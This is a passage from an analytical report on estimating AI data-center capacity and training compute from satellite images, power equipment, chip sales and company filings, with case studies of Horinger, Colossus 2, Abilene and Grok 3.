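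Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when one of them is imprecise. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch's calculations for the first Colossus site gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts, which is consistent with the published capacity of 300. The same range would also have been consistent with a capacity of 200 or 500.

### Horinger, a site with few documents

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a harder case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has no permits like those available in Texas or Nebraska, so it relies on images, the cooling model, company disclosures and chip supply. Builders began clearing all three of the campus's zones in October 2023, but only two later received enough cooling equipment for AI chips, so Epoch leaves the third out of its AI estimate.

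Epoch looked at each building's cooling towers to tell whether it was working. Some satellites record the different colours of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smudges. Epoch found such smudges on building 1 in June 2025 and dated its opening to that image. In March 2026, water vapour had condensed above some of building 1's towers, a sign that they were still running. Building 4 also had towers by then, but Epoch judged that it was not yet working at full capacity, because there was no vapour above them and a crane stood over the building. An image from 12 May showed moving fans and parked cars, and Epoch counted building 4 from that day. It added building 5 in August on the same kind of evidence.

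Moving fans are more direct evidence that a site is operating than a finished exterior, since they show that the building is giving off heat, but they don't show how many of its racks are full. A missing vapour cloud is a weaker sign of inactivity than a still fan, because vapour also depends on the weather. Thermal images might eventually help. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can measure heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. Epoch already uses some thermal images from drones.

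Around 23 September 2026, a local government announced that building 2 had completed its acceptance filing. Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was finished, allowed three months for the servers, and estimated that the building would open on 22 December.

A site's estimated capacity also depends on how full its buildings are. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put the campus's IT power for AI at up to 286 megawatts. Epoch's page on the site gives 216 megawatts for the same four buildings once building 2 opens. Epoch's figure is lower because it multiplies each building's capacity by the reported rack occupancy in the Horinger area, about 76%. The correction is sensible, but the rate describes the whole area and may not be right for Huawei's own buildings.

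*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch compared its 286-megawatt estimate with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The estimate falls between those figures, which makes it plausible but doesn't confirm it. If the facility draws 1.2 times as much power as its IT equipment, running 286 megawatts of IT equipment would take 343 megawatts, more than the substation could supply if it is the only source. The substation's capacity fits better with partly filled buildings.

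With three buildings working, the Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100e, about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. According to Xataka, Epoch's estimate assumes about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, inferred from sales. This chip count is the least certain part of the estimate. At 170 megawatts, Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. An analyst who measured the cooling perfectly but assumed Nvidia's chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of 2.6.

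The method can therefore work with very few documents. At Horinger it gives fairly good opening dates and a reasonable estimate of power. The estimate of computing capacity depends much more on what Epoch knows about Huawei's chip supply from sources other than images.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's 80% range for IT power is a factor of 1.4 either way, which puts Horinger's 170 megawatts between about 120 and 240. The range has narrowed slightly since the database began. *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, an article on the Polish hardware site PurePC, gives the earlier 80% range as 66% to 150% of the estimate.

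Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch's cooling model predicts, depending on how its operator runs it. Epoch has seen smaller errors in practice. The model was nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch could find the true cooling capacity. In other cases, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips. These comparisons probably somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, which reduced the largest error.

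Errors of this kind don't average out across a campus. If eight buildings have the same chillers and the model overestimates the capacity of one chiller by 20%, it overestimates the capacity of all eight buildings by 20%.

An analyst who mistakes the type of cooling can be wrong by much more than a factor of 1.4. When Epoch first applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site, it got 1.5 gigawatts, ten times the power of a building at Abilene. Epoch recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. Both types look like boxes with fans on top, but a cooling tower evaporates water and can remove far more heat per fan. This error was large enough to notice easily, but a similar one at a smaller site might have produced a believable number.

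Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover some buildings. The standard AWS data center, for example, has no obvious cooling fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, so an outsider has to estimate its capacity from other evidence. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power, but other designs may cause new problems for the model. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for up to 800 megawatts of IT power with a cooling design that has no central chillers.

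Even an accurate capacity figure shows only how much power a site could use. According to Epoch AI, average power consumption at the data centers it tracks is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their actual power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show the hardware indoors, but defends their use for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. The evidence from Abilene and Horinger supports this narrower claim. Where the chip type is known, as at Abilene, the capacity estimate is good enough to use in calculations. Elsewhere, the images mainly establish when a building opened and roughly how much power it can use.

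Finally, the database omits many sites. When it started in November 2025, its 13 sites held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44% of delivered capacity for September 2026. By 6 November the estimate was 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide because the share depends on both the capacity of each site and an estimate of all the AI chips in the world.

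Coverage is probably better for the giant campuses that matter most for pretraining, because they are hard to hide and attract news reports. Epoch AI expects the gaps to include many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Adding up a developer's known sites may therefore understate the compute it had available for a run, since it may also be training at a site that nobody has identified.

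## Checking capacity against power supply, chip orders and filings

A forecaster can check a power estimate based on satellite images against the site's power supply, the company's chip orders and its filings. The power supply limits how much equipment the site can run, and the company can't install chips it hasn't bought or leased. If the company offers shares to the public, it also has to describe its assets to investors. The best test of these checks so far is Colossus 2 in Memphis, where outsiders published capacity estimates months before SpaceX's own figures became public.

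### Power equipment on the site

The combined capacity of a site's substations and turbines is an upper limit on its facility power. Dividing that capacity by the facility-to-IT ratio gives a limit on IT power. For example, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts 300 megawatts from the grid and 198 from gas turbines at Colossus 1. At a ratio of 1.4, that supply could run 356 megawatts of IT equipment, slightly more than the 340 that Epoch AI lists.

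Turbines are harder to count than substations because companies can bring them in and remove them within weeks. In May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran entirely on gas turbines at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The civil rights and environmental groups that sued xAI in April believed it had 33 turbines there. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, in satellite images from mid-May.

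Permits and orders can cover machines that are not on the site. In March, Mississippi approved 41 permanent generators for Southaven, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, but xAI had installed none of them by mid-May. The 59 turbines on the site were temporary units on trailers, which the state exempts from permits for up to a year. Another 1.9 gigawatts of turbines were on order. Adding the approved and ordered capacity to that of the temporary turbines would give 4.4 gigawatts, more than three times what was there. Permits for backup generators also show only what a company plans.

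A single supplier's order book can also give too low a figure. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reported that the turbine rental company Solaris expected to have over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. Southaven alone had more than that a year earlier, presumably because xAI also got turbines elsewhere.

Even an exact turbine count gives only the power a site could draw. A site that generates its own electricity needs spare turbines for repairs, and its owner may install turbines before the chips arrive. Measured load would show how much power the site uses, but operators and utilities rarely publish it. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), which studies how AI data centers affect the grid, uses modelled load because real-world data are missing.

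### The power swings of a training run

Detailed load measurements might even reveal what a site is doing. In a synchronous run, all the chips wait for gradients at the same time and draw much less power while waiting, so the site's load rises and falls with each training step. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts in its 2024 Llama 3 paper, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Load also changed suddenly when chips waited for a checkpoint or when a whole job started or stopped.

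*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates how large the swings could be. It assumes that an H100 draws 700 watts at full power and 100 when idle, and that power supplies are 90% efficient. For 100,000 chips:

100,000 × (700 W − 100 W) / 0.9 = 66.7 MW

The load would swing by this amount every one to ten seconds if all the chips went idle together. *EasyRider* (2026) states that large clusters can shed a similar proportion of their load, 80% to 95%, within fractions of a second.

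A power meter might show whether a data center is training a model or running inference, which a satellite image can't. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* by simulating a meter on a data center's power input. If the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings per second. All the data was simulated, and other loads with a regular rhythm can also trigger the detector.

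Grid operators already collect readings from substations, but only about once a second, which is too slow for that method. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, look for slower disturbances, lasting 10 to 30 seconds, that affect several substations at once. Their index measures how much of the total variation follows one shared pattern. If all N substations vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the index is:

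index = (1 + (N − 1) · ρ) / N

Three unrelated sites would score 1/3, and three sites with a correlation of 0.7 would score 0.8, so a utility might notice a run that spans several campuses. This method has also been tested only in simulations, and an outsider would need the utility's data to use it. No such data exist for a site without a grid connection, such as Colossus 2 in May 2026.

Operators also have good reason to remove power swings, because they strain the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that draws extra power to smooth the load. On a large training cluster, the software eliminated the pulses caused by training. A steady load is therefore no evidence that a site isn't training, and for now power swings are of little use to a forecaster without access to a meter.

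### From a chip sale to a working chip

Chip sales limit the total computing capacity of all sites. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI uses the company's revenue and the prices of its chips. Nvidia doesn't consistently report revenue for each type of chip, so Epoch divides up each quarter's total using details from the company's earnings commentary. If one type brought in $20 billion at an average price of $40,000, Nvidia sold 500,000 of them. A 20% error in that type's share of revenue would cause a 20% error in the count.

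In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, partly because Nvidia has disclosed some shipment figures. It is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium, because the evidence is indirect and few analysts cover the chip. A forecaster can therefore check Abilene, which uses Nvidia chips, against chip sales more easily than New Carlisle, which uses Trainium2.

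The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. It bases each company's share on analysts' figures and capital spending. But it derives its xAI figure from data-center capacity, so that figure can't be used to check the capacity of Colossus 2.

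A company's chip purchases also don't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

Epoch assumes a delay of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use, which seems reasonable given the first buildings at Abilene and Colossus 2. Building 1 at Abilene opened about three months after the first racks were delivered in June 2025. At Colossus 2, a post by Elon Musk cited by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues shows racks in place in July 2025, and the first cluster was working by 19 October.

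In both cases the three months start when racks arrive. The chips can be sold earlier, since other companies may build them into servers and racks before delivery. Some chips also start running long before the whole building is in use. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle* reported in July 2025, a month after the first delivery, that early training and inference jobs were already running at Abilene.

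### What counts as one GB200

A chip count is useful only if its unit is clear, as early reports about Abilene show. In March 2025, Bloomberg cited one anonymous source as saying that the site would have 16,000 of Nvidia's "GB200 semiconductors" by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026 (reprinted in Financial Express, *OpenAI, Oracle Eye Nvidia Chips for Stargate*, 2025). Crusoe gave a figure of up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s" per building, or up to 400,000 across the eight buildings, which is more than six times Bloomberg's 64,000.

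Nesov used cost and power to interpret Bloomberg's figures. He doubted them because a data center with 16,000 Blackwell chips would cost only about $1 billion, far less than OpenAI could afford. Even 64,000 chips would equal only 160,000 H100s, fewer than xAI already had at Colossus 1.

Nesov instead used power to interpret Crusoe's figure as 50,000 chips. He used an estimate of 2 kilowatts per Blackwell chip, including its share of the power used by the rest of the data center. Crusoe gave a little over 200 megawatts for the first two buildings, or about 100 megawatts each, enough for about 50,000 chips. The table shows how much power a building would need under different readings of "50,000 GB200 NVL72s". Each Blackwell chip is made of two pieces of silicon, called dies.

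| What Crusoe might have counted | Blackwell chips per building | Power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 25,000 | 50 MW |
| Chips | 50,000 | 100 MW |
| Boards with two chips | 100,000 | 200 MW |
| Racks with 72 chips | 3,600,000 | 7,200 MW |

The same test explains Crusoe's July 2024 figure of 100,000 "GPUs" per building. Crusoe must have been counting dies, since 100,000 dies make 50,000 chips.

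Bloomberg's figures were harder to explain, because 64,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each need 128 megawatts, enough for little more than one of the eight buildings. Nesov noticed that the increase from 16,000 to 64,000 was fourfold, like the increase from two buildings to eight. He suggested that the figures might cover the whole campus but count units of eight chips, since Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in groups of eight. The campus would then have 128,000 chips at first and 512,000 in the end, and the 512,000 would need 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts.

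Later evidence supports Crusoe's count. Notebookcheck reports that Oracle agreed to buy about 400,000 GB200 "super-chips" for around $40 billion. Abilene's power supply fits 400,000 individual chips better than 400,000 two-chip boards. Its 824 megawatts of IT power would provide 2.06 kilowatts per chip for 400,000 chips, but only 1.03 kilowatts for 800,000, less than the 1.2 kilowatts that the chip alone can draw. Epoch's estimate of 1,019,000 H100e for the full site also implies about 400,000 chips.

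The estimate from Nesov's eight-chip theory was therefore 28% too high, but much closer than Bloomberg's figure taken literally. The origin of the 64,000 figure remains unclear. Data Center Dynamics repeated it in *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* without questioning the unit, so finding the same number in several articles wouldn't have helped a forecaster.

Cost would not have clearly shown whether Oracle's $40 billion order was for 400,000 chips or 800,000. The order comes to $100,000 per chip at the lower count and $50,000 at the higher one. Epoch's estimate for the first cluster at Colossus 2 falls between the two, at about $83,000 per chip for the whole facility.

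### Colossus 2: the claim, the estimates and the filing

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and was the first gigawatt-scale AI training cluster. Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, published on 18 January, adds that he promised 1.5 gigawatts by April. According to Tom's Hardware, the gigawatt figure referred to a site with 550,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI replied that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter. It expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May.

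The power supply was also inconsistent with Musk's claim. Cleanview lists 27 turbines at Southaven in late 2025, totaling 495 megawatts. At a ratio of 1.4 between total power and IT power, they could run about 350 megawatts of IT equipment. xAI had added some turbines by mid-January, but it would have needed to double their capacity within weeks to supply a gigawatt.

SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, then disclosed chip counts and power figures in its share-offering prospectus, which was public by 20 May 2026. Epoch AI matched each cluster in the filing to a construction stage in its own images. In the table, "previous image" is the date of the last image in which Epoch judged the cluster was not yet working.

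| Cluster | Chips in the filing | "Compute power" in the filing | Previous image | Working by | Site total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 8 Sept 2025 | 19 Oct 2025 | 278,000 |
| Second | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 13 Jan 2026 | 6 Apr 2026 | 556,000 |
| Third | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 6 Apr 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 1,112,000 |

SpaceX must mean individual chips when it says "processors", because the first cluster has 1.9 kilowatts of server power for each one. If it meant two-chip boards, each chip would have less than a kilowatt.

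Epoch's current figures for IT power are the filing's figures multiplied by 1.14 (the site's 830 megawatts become 946), so they can't be used to test Epoch's method. A fair test has to use estimates that outsiders made before the filing.

For the earliest estimate, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 chillers on an image from 22 August 2025, estimated about 200 megawatts of cooling, and concluded that this was enough for roughly 110,000 GB200 chips. The filing gave the same number eight months later. The match may be partly luck, since their cooling estimate was below the cluster's 239 megawatts of IT power. They may also have known the chip count that Musk had posted, which is among Epoch's sources.

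Epoch's timeline also supports its January reading. It shows only the first cluster working on 13 January, with 239 megawatts of IT power, or about 335 megawatts of facility power. Musk claimed a gigawatt, about three times the facility figure. That fits the plan for the site, since 550,000 chips at 1.9 kilowatts each would need slightly more than a gigawatt. Epoch puts the site at 440,000 chips in June, so Musk seems to have announced planned capacity as if it were already working.

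With a ratio of 1.4, facility power was about 690 megawatts on 6 April and 1,320 megawatts on 15 June. The site therefore passed one gigawatt between those dates, eleven weeks to five months after Musk's announcement. Epoch AI's forecast of May was about right, but the February date it had forecast the previous November was too early.

For June, Epoch's cooling model gave about 850 megawatts of IT power and its turbine calculation about 900, both within about 10% of the 946 based on the filing. These estimates are weaker confirmation than those from 2025 because Epoch already knew which figure to expect. Epoch also had to judge whether the third cluster was working, since the filing described it as the next phase of expansion.

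In mid-May, an analyst who looked only at the turbines would have got a misleading estimate of how many chips were working. The turbines could supply 1.3 gigawatts, enough to run about 930 megawatts of IT equipment, but the last firm figure for working chips was 490 megawatts. The extra turbines may have been ready for the third cluster, which Epoch found working a month later, or some of that cluster may already have been running.

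This gap makes estimates of training compute less certain. If the second cluster opened right after the January image instead of on 6 April, the site could have done another 7.7e26 FLOP under the 16-bit rule, more than Grok 4's entire training compute. For the third cluster, the uncertainty is 1.3e27 FLOP.

### What else the filing contains

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, also reports a combined "Nameplate Compute Draw" of 1.0 gigawatt for its two Memphis sites as of 31 March 2026. SpaceX calculates this by multiplying the number of installed chips by their "all-in power draw", leaving out cooling and other facility overheads. It notes that the figure doesn't represent actual power consumption.

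SpaceX's *DRS*, an earlier confidential draft, gives 0.7 gigawatts for the same two sites. That agrees well with Epoch's timeline, which lists about 300 megawatts of server power at Colossus 1 and 430 megawatts for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, for a total of 0.73 gigawatts.

The later figure is harder to reconcile with the timeline because it leaves about 270 megawatts unexplained, enough to power some 135,000 GB300 chips. It seems likely that SpaceX had installed a large part of the third cluster by the end of March but still lacked the cooling to run it, because an image from 6 April shows the second array of coolers only half finished. SpaceX may also use a broader definition of power draw than Epoch assumes. But even with all of Epoch's IT power included, the two sites had only 830 megawatts. A forecaster who treated the gigawatt as working capacity would probably have dated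 the third cluster too early.

In its filing, SpaceX says it brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, but xAI bought the building on 7 March 2025, 226 days before Epoch's opening date of 19 October. SpaceX may have counted from the start of installation, since 91 days before 19 October is 20 July, close to when the first racks appeared. Filling a building also takes about a quarter elsewhere.

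Capital spending is a loose check that can reveal an estimate several times too large, but not an error of 20%. SpaceX's AI segment spent $26.5 billion on capital equipment from 2023 through March 2026, while Epoch's cost estimates for both sites totaled $31.5 billion in early April. Leased chips or unpaid bills could explain the difference, or Epoch's prices could be too high.

The prospectus also includes information about how the capacity was used, which can't be determined from power equipment or chip orders. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX states that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The same passage describes an agreement that gives Anthropic access to capacity at both Memphis sites for $1.25 billion a month, with reduced fees in May and June 2026 while that capacity ramped up. So by the time the third cluster was working, the site's total capacity was no longer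 a safe estimate of what SpaceX could use for its own training run.

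## From a site's capacity to the compute of one run

A forecaster can know exactly how many chips work at a site and still not know how much compute went into any one model, as the sale of capacity at the Memphis sites to Anthropic illustrates. The forecaster would also need to know who used the chips, what share of them the training run used, when the run started and ended, how efficiently the chips ran and in which number format, and whether the run also used chips elsewhere.

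Developers have to do a similar calculation to find out whether a model exceeds a legal threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer them this hardware-based formula:

C = N · L · H · U

It multiplies the same four quantities as before: the number of chips (N), the duration (L), the peak speed per chip (H) and the average utilisation (U). If N changes, developers add up the compute from each period, as in the calculation for Abilene. In one worked example, a small language model took 370,000 H100-hours. With a 16-bit peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5e23 FLOP.

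The European Commission expects a developer's estimate to be accurate to within 30%. An outsider is unlikely to do as well, because the developer can look up all four inputs in its own records.

For the largest models, the compute counted under the law includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public, even data the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a larger model from which this one learned. An estimate of pretraining alone can therefore be lower than the legally relevant figure.

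### Who uses the site

Contracts and filings are the best evidence of who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips there and Anthropic as their user. Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of the site's compute, and Epoch assumes this use began on 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June shows no major change since February, apart from some solar panels beside the building.

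A forecaster who relied on images would have kept attributing 276,000 H100e to SpaceXAI. The compute assigned to the wrong company from June through August would total 846,000 H100e-months, or 8.5e26 FLOP under the 16-bit rule, which is more than Grok 4's entire training compute.

Ownership is also a poor guide at Google and Meta, even though their AI labs belong to the companies that own the sites. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses, such as recommendation systems. Meta's compute was split about equally between frontier AI and recommendations in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

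An error factor is a poor way to describe uncertainty about which company uses a building, because a company either has the use of it or doesn't. It is better to make a separate estimate for each plausible user and say how likely each one is, since an average of the estimates would describe a situation that nobody expects.

### The run's share of the chips

A developer that has a site to itself still needs chips for experiments and for serving customers. The best public figures on this are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion reported for training and $2 billion for research, which Epoch derived from a reported $1 billion expense by assuming that OpenAI spread the cost over two years. The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors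 in September 2024, so those for the last quarter were projections.

Only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu compare this share with those at Z.ai and MiniMax.

GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that money. Epoch AI gives 80% ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for its cluster and 90 to 165 days for the run. The geometric midpoints are 63,000 chips and 122 days, which make 257,000 H100-months, or 2.6e26 FLOP in 16-bit. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total capacity grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100e over 2024. If it grew smoothly, the company had about 2.6 million H100e-months available that year, ten times what its largest run used.

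GPT-4.5's share of OpenAI's compute was larger while the run was under way. On the same assumption, OpenAI had around 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, so the run used between a fifth and a half of them. The yearly share is much lower because the run lasted only a few months and capacity kept growing after it ended.

More chips don't guarantee a larger run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results at the time by putting more compute into post-training, the training that follows pretraining. New methods for training models to reason let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a developer could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million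 of post-training.

OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more time, and competitors were putting pressure on it to release something. Its spending on research and development compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If its capacity grew smoothly between the year-end figures, it roughly tripled from mid-2024 to spring 2025. A forecaster who scaled up GPT-4.5 in proportion would have overestimated GPT-5's training compute by much more than a factor of three.

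Epoch's judgement about GPT-5 is also an inference, since OpenAI hasn't published either model's compute. But the argument doesn't depend on exact figures, because a company's total capacity only sets an upper limit on the size of its next run.

At a single site built for training, a run's share should be much higher than the company-wide average. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips of a 24,000-chip cluster, or 68%. The first two buildings at Abilene reportedly handled both training and inference. For such a site, a central value of two thirds seems reasonable, with a factor of 1.5 either way, or 44% to 100%. There is no comparable basis for estimating the share at an ordinary cloud site, and it may well be zero.

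### When the run started and ended

Developers sometimes say when a run ended, especially if a release is near, but they are less likely to say when it began. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI can say only that training likely started in May 2024 and finished in September.

Pretraining must end by the release date, but the gap between the two varies widely. It was about six weeks for Grok 3 and about five months for GPT-4.5. Subtracting a typical gap from the release date can give an end date that is wrong by months. On a growing site, that error matters more than an equally large error in the start date, as the Abilene runs showed.

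Without any dates for a run, a forecaster has to assume its length. Epoch AI starts its projections from 100 days, based on runs such as Grok 3 and GPT-4. Its low projection keeps frontier runs at that length because competition forces developers to release models often. Runs lengthen by 31% a year at first in its high projection, and by 13% in its median one. Counting from early 2025, these rates give roughly 120 days for a run in autumn 2026, with a range from 100 to 155.

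A factor of 1.4 either side of 120 days gives a slightly wider range, from 86 to 168 days. The extra width seems justified because the projection is based on a few runs and the lengths of the largest recent runs are not public. Epoch's range for GPT-4.5 is almost as wide, even though there is some direct evidence about that run.

Even exact start and end dates can overstate the training time if the developer stopped in between. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August 2026 that affected reinforcement learning for models the company planned to deploy. That pause may not have interrupted any pretraining, because reinforcement learning usually comes later. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, which was a much broader pause.

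If a run pauses for two weeks in a 120-day period, it trains for 106 days, so an estimate that counts all 120 overstates its compute by 13%. On a growing site, the compute lost depends on when the pause comes. A two-week pause at Abilene in January 2026 would have reduced the compute of a run using the whole site by 1.2e26 FLOP. In late September, with six buildings working, the same pause would have reduced it by 3.6e26 FLOP. The chips can do other work during a pause, so an outsider may see no change at the site.

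Capacity can also fall during a run. In September 2025 xAI was replacing the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate for the site from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e until November. Over those 51 days, the difference is 1.1e26 FLOP.

### Utilisation and number format

Outsiders have to estimate a run's utilisation from other runs. Meta reported 41% to 43% for the main stages of Llama 3. Epoch AI uses 20% to 60%, the range in its historical data, and the European Commission's worked examples use 50%. Denain and Wu assume only 15% to 35% for pretraining at Chinese developers, because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. For a frontier developer that trains with 16-bit numbers on a modern cluster, an estimate of 40% with a factor of 1.3 either way covers 31% to 52%. This is narrower than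 Epoch's range, which includes older and less efficient runs.

Published utilisation figures don't always measure the same thing. Llama 3's 41% covers only the time when training steps were running. Meta reported useful training for over 90% of the time, so the average over the whole run could be as low as 37%. Some figures include recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The European Commission excludes recomputation from training compute. Forecasters should exclude it too, because otherwise a run that recomputes more will appear to have trained a larger model.

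Reinforcement learning has far lower utilisation, because the chips spend much of the time generating answers for the model to learn from. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. A month of reinforcement learning therefore adds much less compute than a month of pretraining on the same chips. Assuming 40% utilisation for the whole period from the start of pretraining to release would greatly overestimate the total.

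The European Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so an 8-bit run can count for up to twice as much as a 16-bit run of the same length on the same chips. Evidence about a run's precision comes mainly from technical reports by developers that publish their models. Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit numbers unless a developer stated otherwise, and found only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, that was trained in 8-bit.

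A forecaster should choose the format and the utilisation together. Epoch AI points out that its starting assumption could describe 16-bit training at 50% utilisation or 8-bit training at 25%. Both give about 4.9e14 FLOP per second on an H100. Applying a utilisation measured in 16-bit training to the 8-bit peak assumes that switching to 8-bit doubled the real speed, which is the most favourable case. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit, an H100 does about 1.5e21 FLOP a month, halfway between the two rules of thumb. Giving one total for each format is the clearest way to report the result.

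### Chips at other sites

All of this assumes the run stayed on one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough, and Google split Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Epoch AI places GPT-4.5's training at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona. The clusters may have been different buildings there, but no public source rules out the use of clusters elsewhere. The largest known site's compute is therefore not an upper limit on a run's compute.

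How far it falls short depends on the developer. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100e and that Anthropic had about 500,000 at New Carlisle. The developer totals below are the medians that Epoch AI published later.

| Developer | Site | Capacity there (H100e) | Developer's total (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 and 2 | 550,000 | 615,000 | 89% |
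| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 500,000 | 1,190,000 | 42% |
| OpenAI | Abilene | 255,000 | 1,743,000 | 15% |

The Memphis sites held nearly all of SpaceXAI's compute, but Abilene held less than a sixth of OpenAI's.

A developer's total capacity for research and training is a safer upper limit. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development (R&D) and inference, which leaves around 870,000 H100e for R&D at the end of the year. A 120-day run using all of that capacity would have reached 3.5e27 FLOP in 16-bit, while the two working buildings at Abilene could have reached 1.0e27 in the same time. OpenAI is very unlikely to have come close to the higher figure, since it would have had to stop its other research and connect sites all over the country. But a forecaster who knows only about Abilene can't rule out a run of, say, 1.5e27.

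### Grok 3 on Colossus 1

Grok 3 is the best case for testing the calculation because its developer had one large site, Colossus 1, and announced when pretraining ended. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 25,000 H100s on 11 August 2024 and 100,000 on 2 September. By 17 February 2025 it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have more memory but the same peak speed.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk's post that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". A summary of the launch presentation, *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, dates the completion to early January. With 5 January as the end date, the run can have lasted at most 125 days on the 100,000 chips:

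100,000 × (125/30) months × 1e21 FLOP per month ≈ 4.2e26 FLOP

Starting in August on the first 25,000 chips would have added only 4%.

Epoch AI estimates 4.6e26 FLOP, about 10% more, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk. It labels the estimate "high-precision". The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a shorter, faster run can give nearly the same total as a longer, slower one. Epoch lists Grok 3's training time as 90 days. If the estimate uses that length and 100,000 chips, each chip must have averaged 5.9e14 FLOP per second. That is 60% of the 16-bit peak, far above what Meta achieved with Llama 3, or 30% of the 8-bit peak, which is quite plausible.

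Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a similar speed. Its estimate of 246 million H100-hours, with a total of 5e26 FLOP, works out to 5.6e14 FLOP per second for each chip. Epoch scaled up the Grok 4 hours from what it knew about Grok 3, so the similarity doesn't confirm the Grok 3 estimate. Epoch also warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

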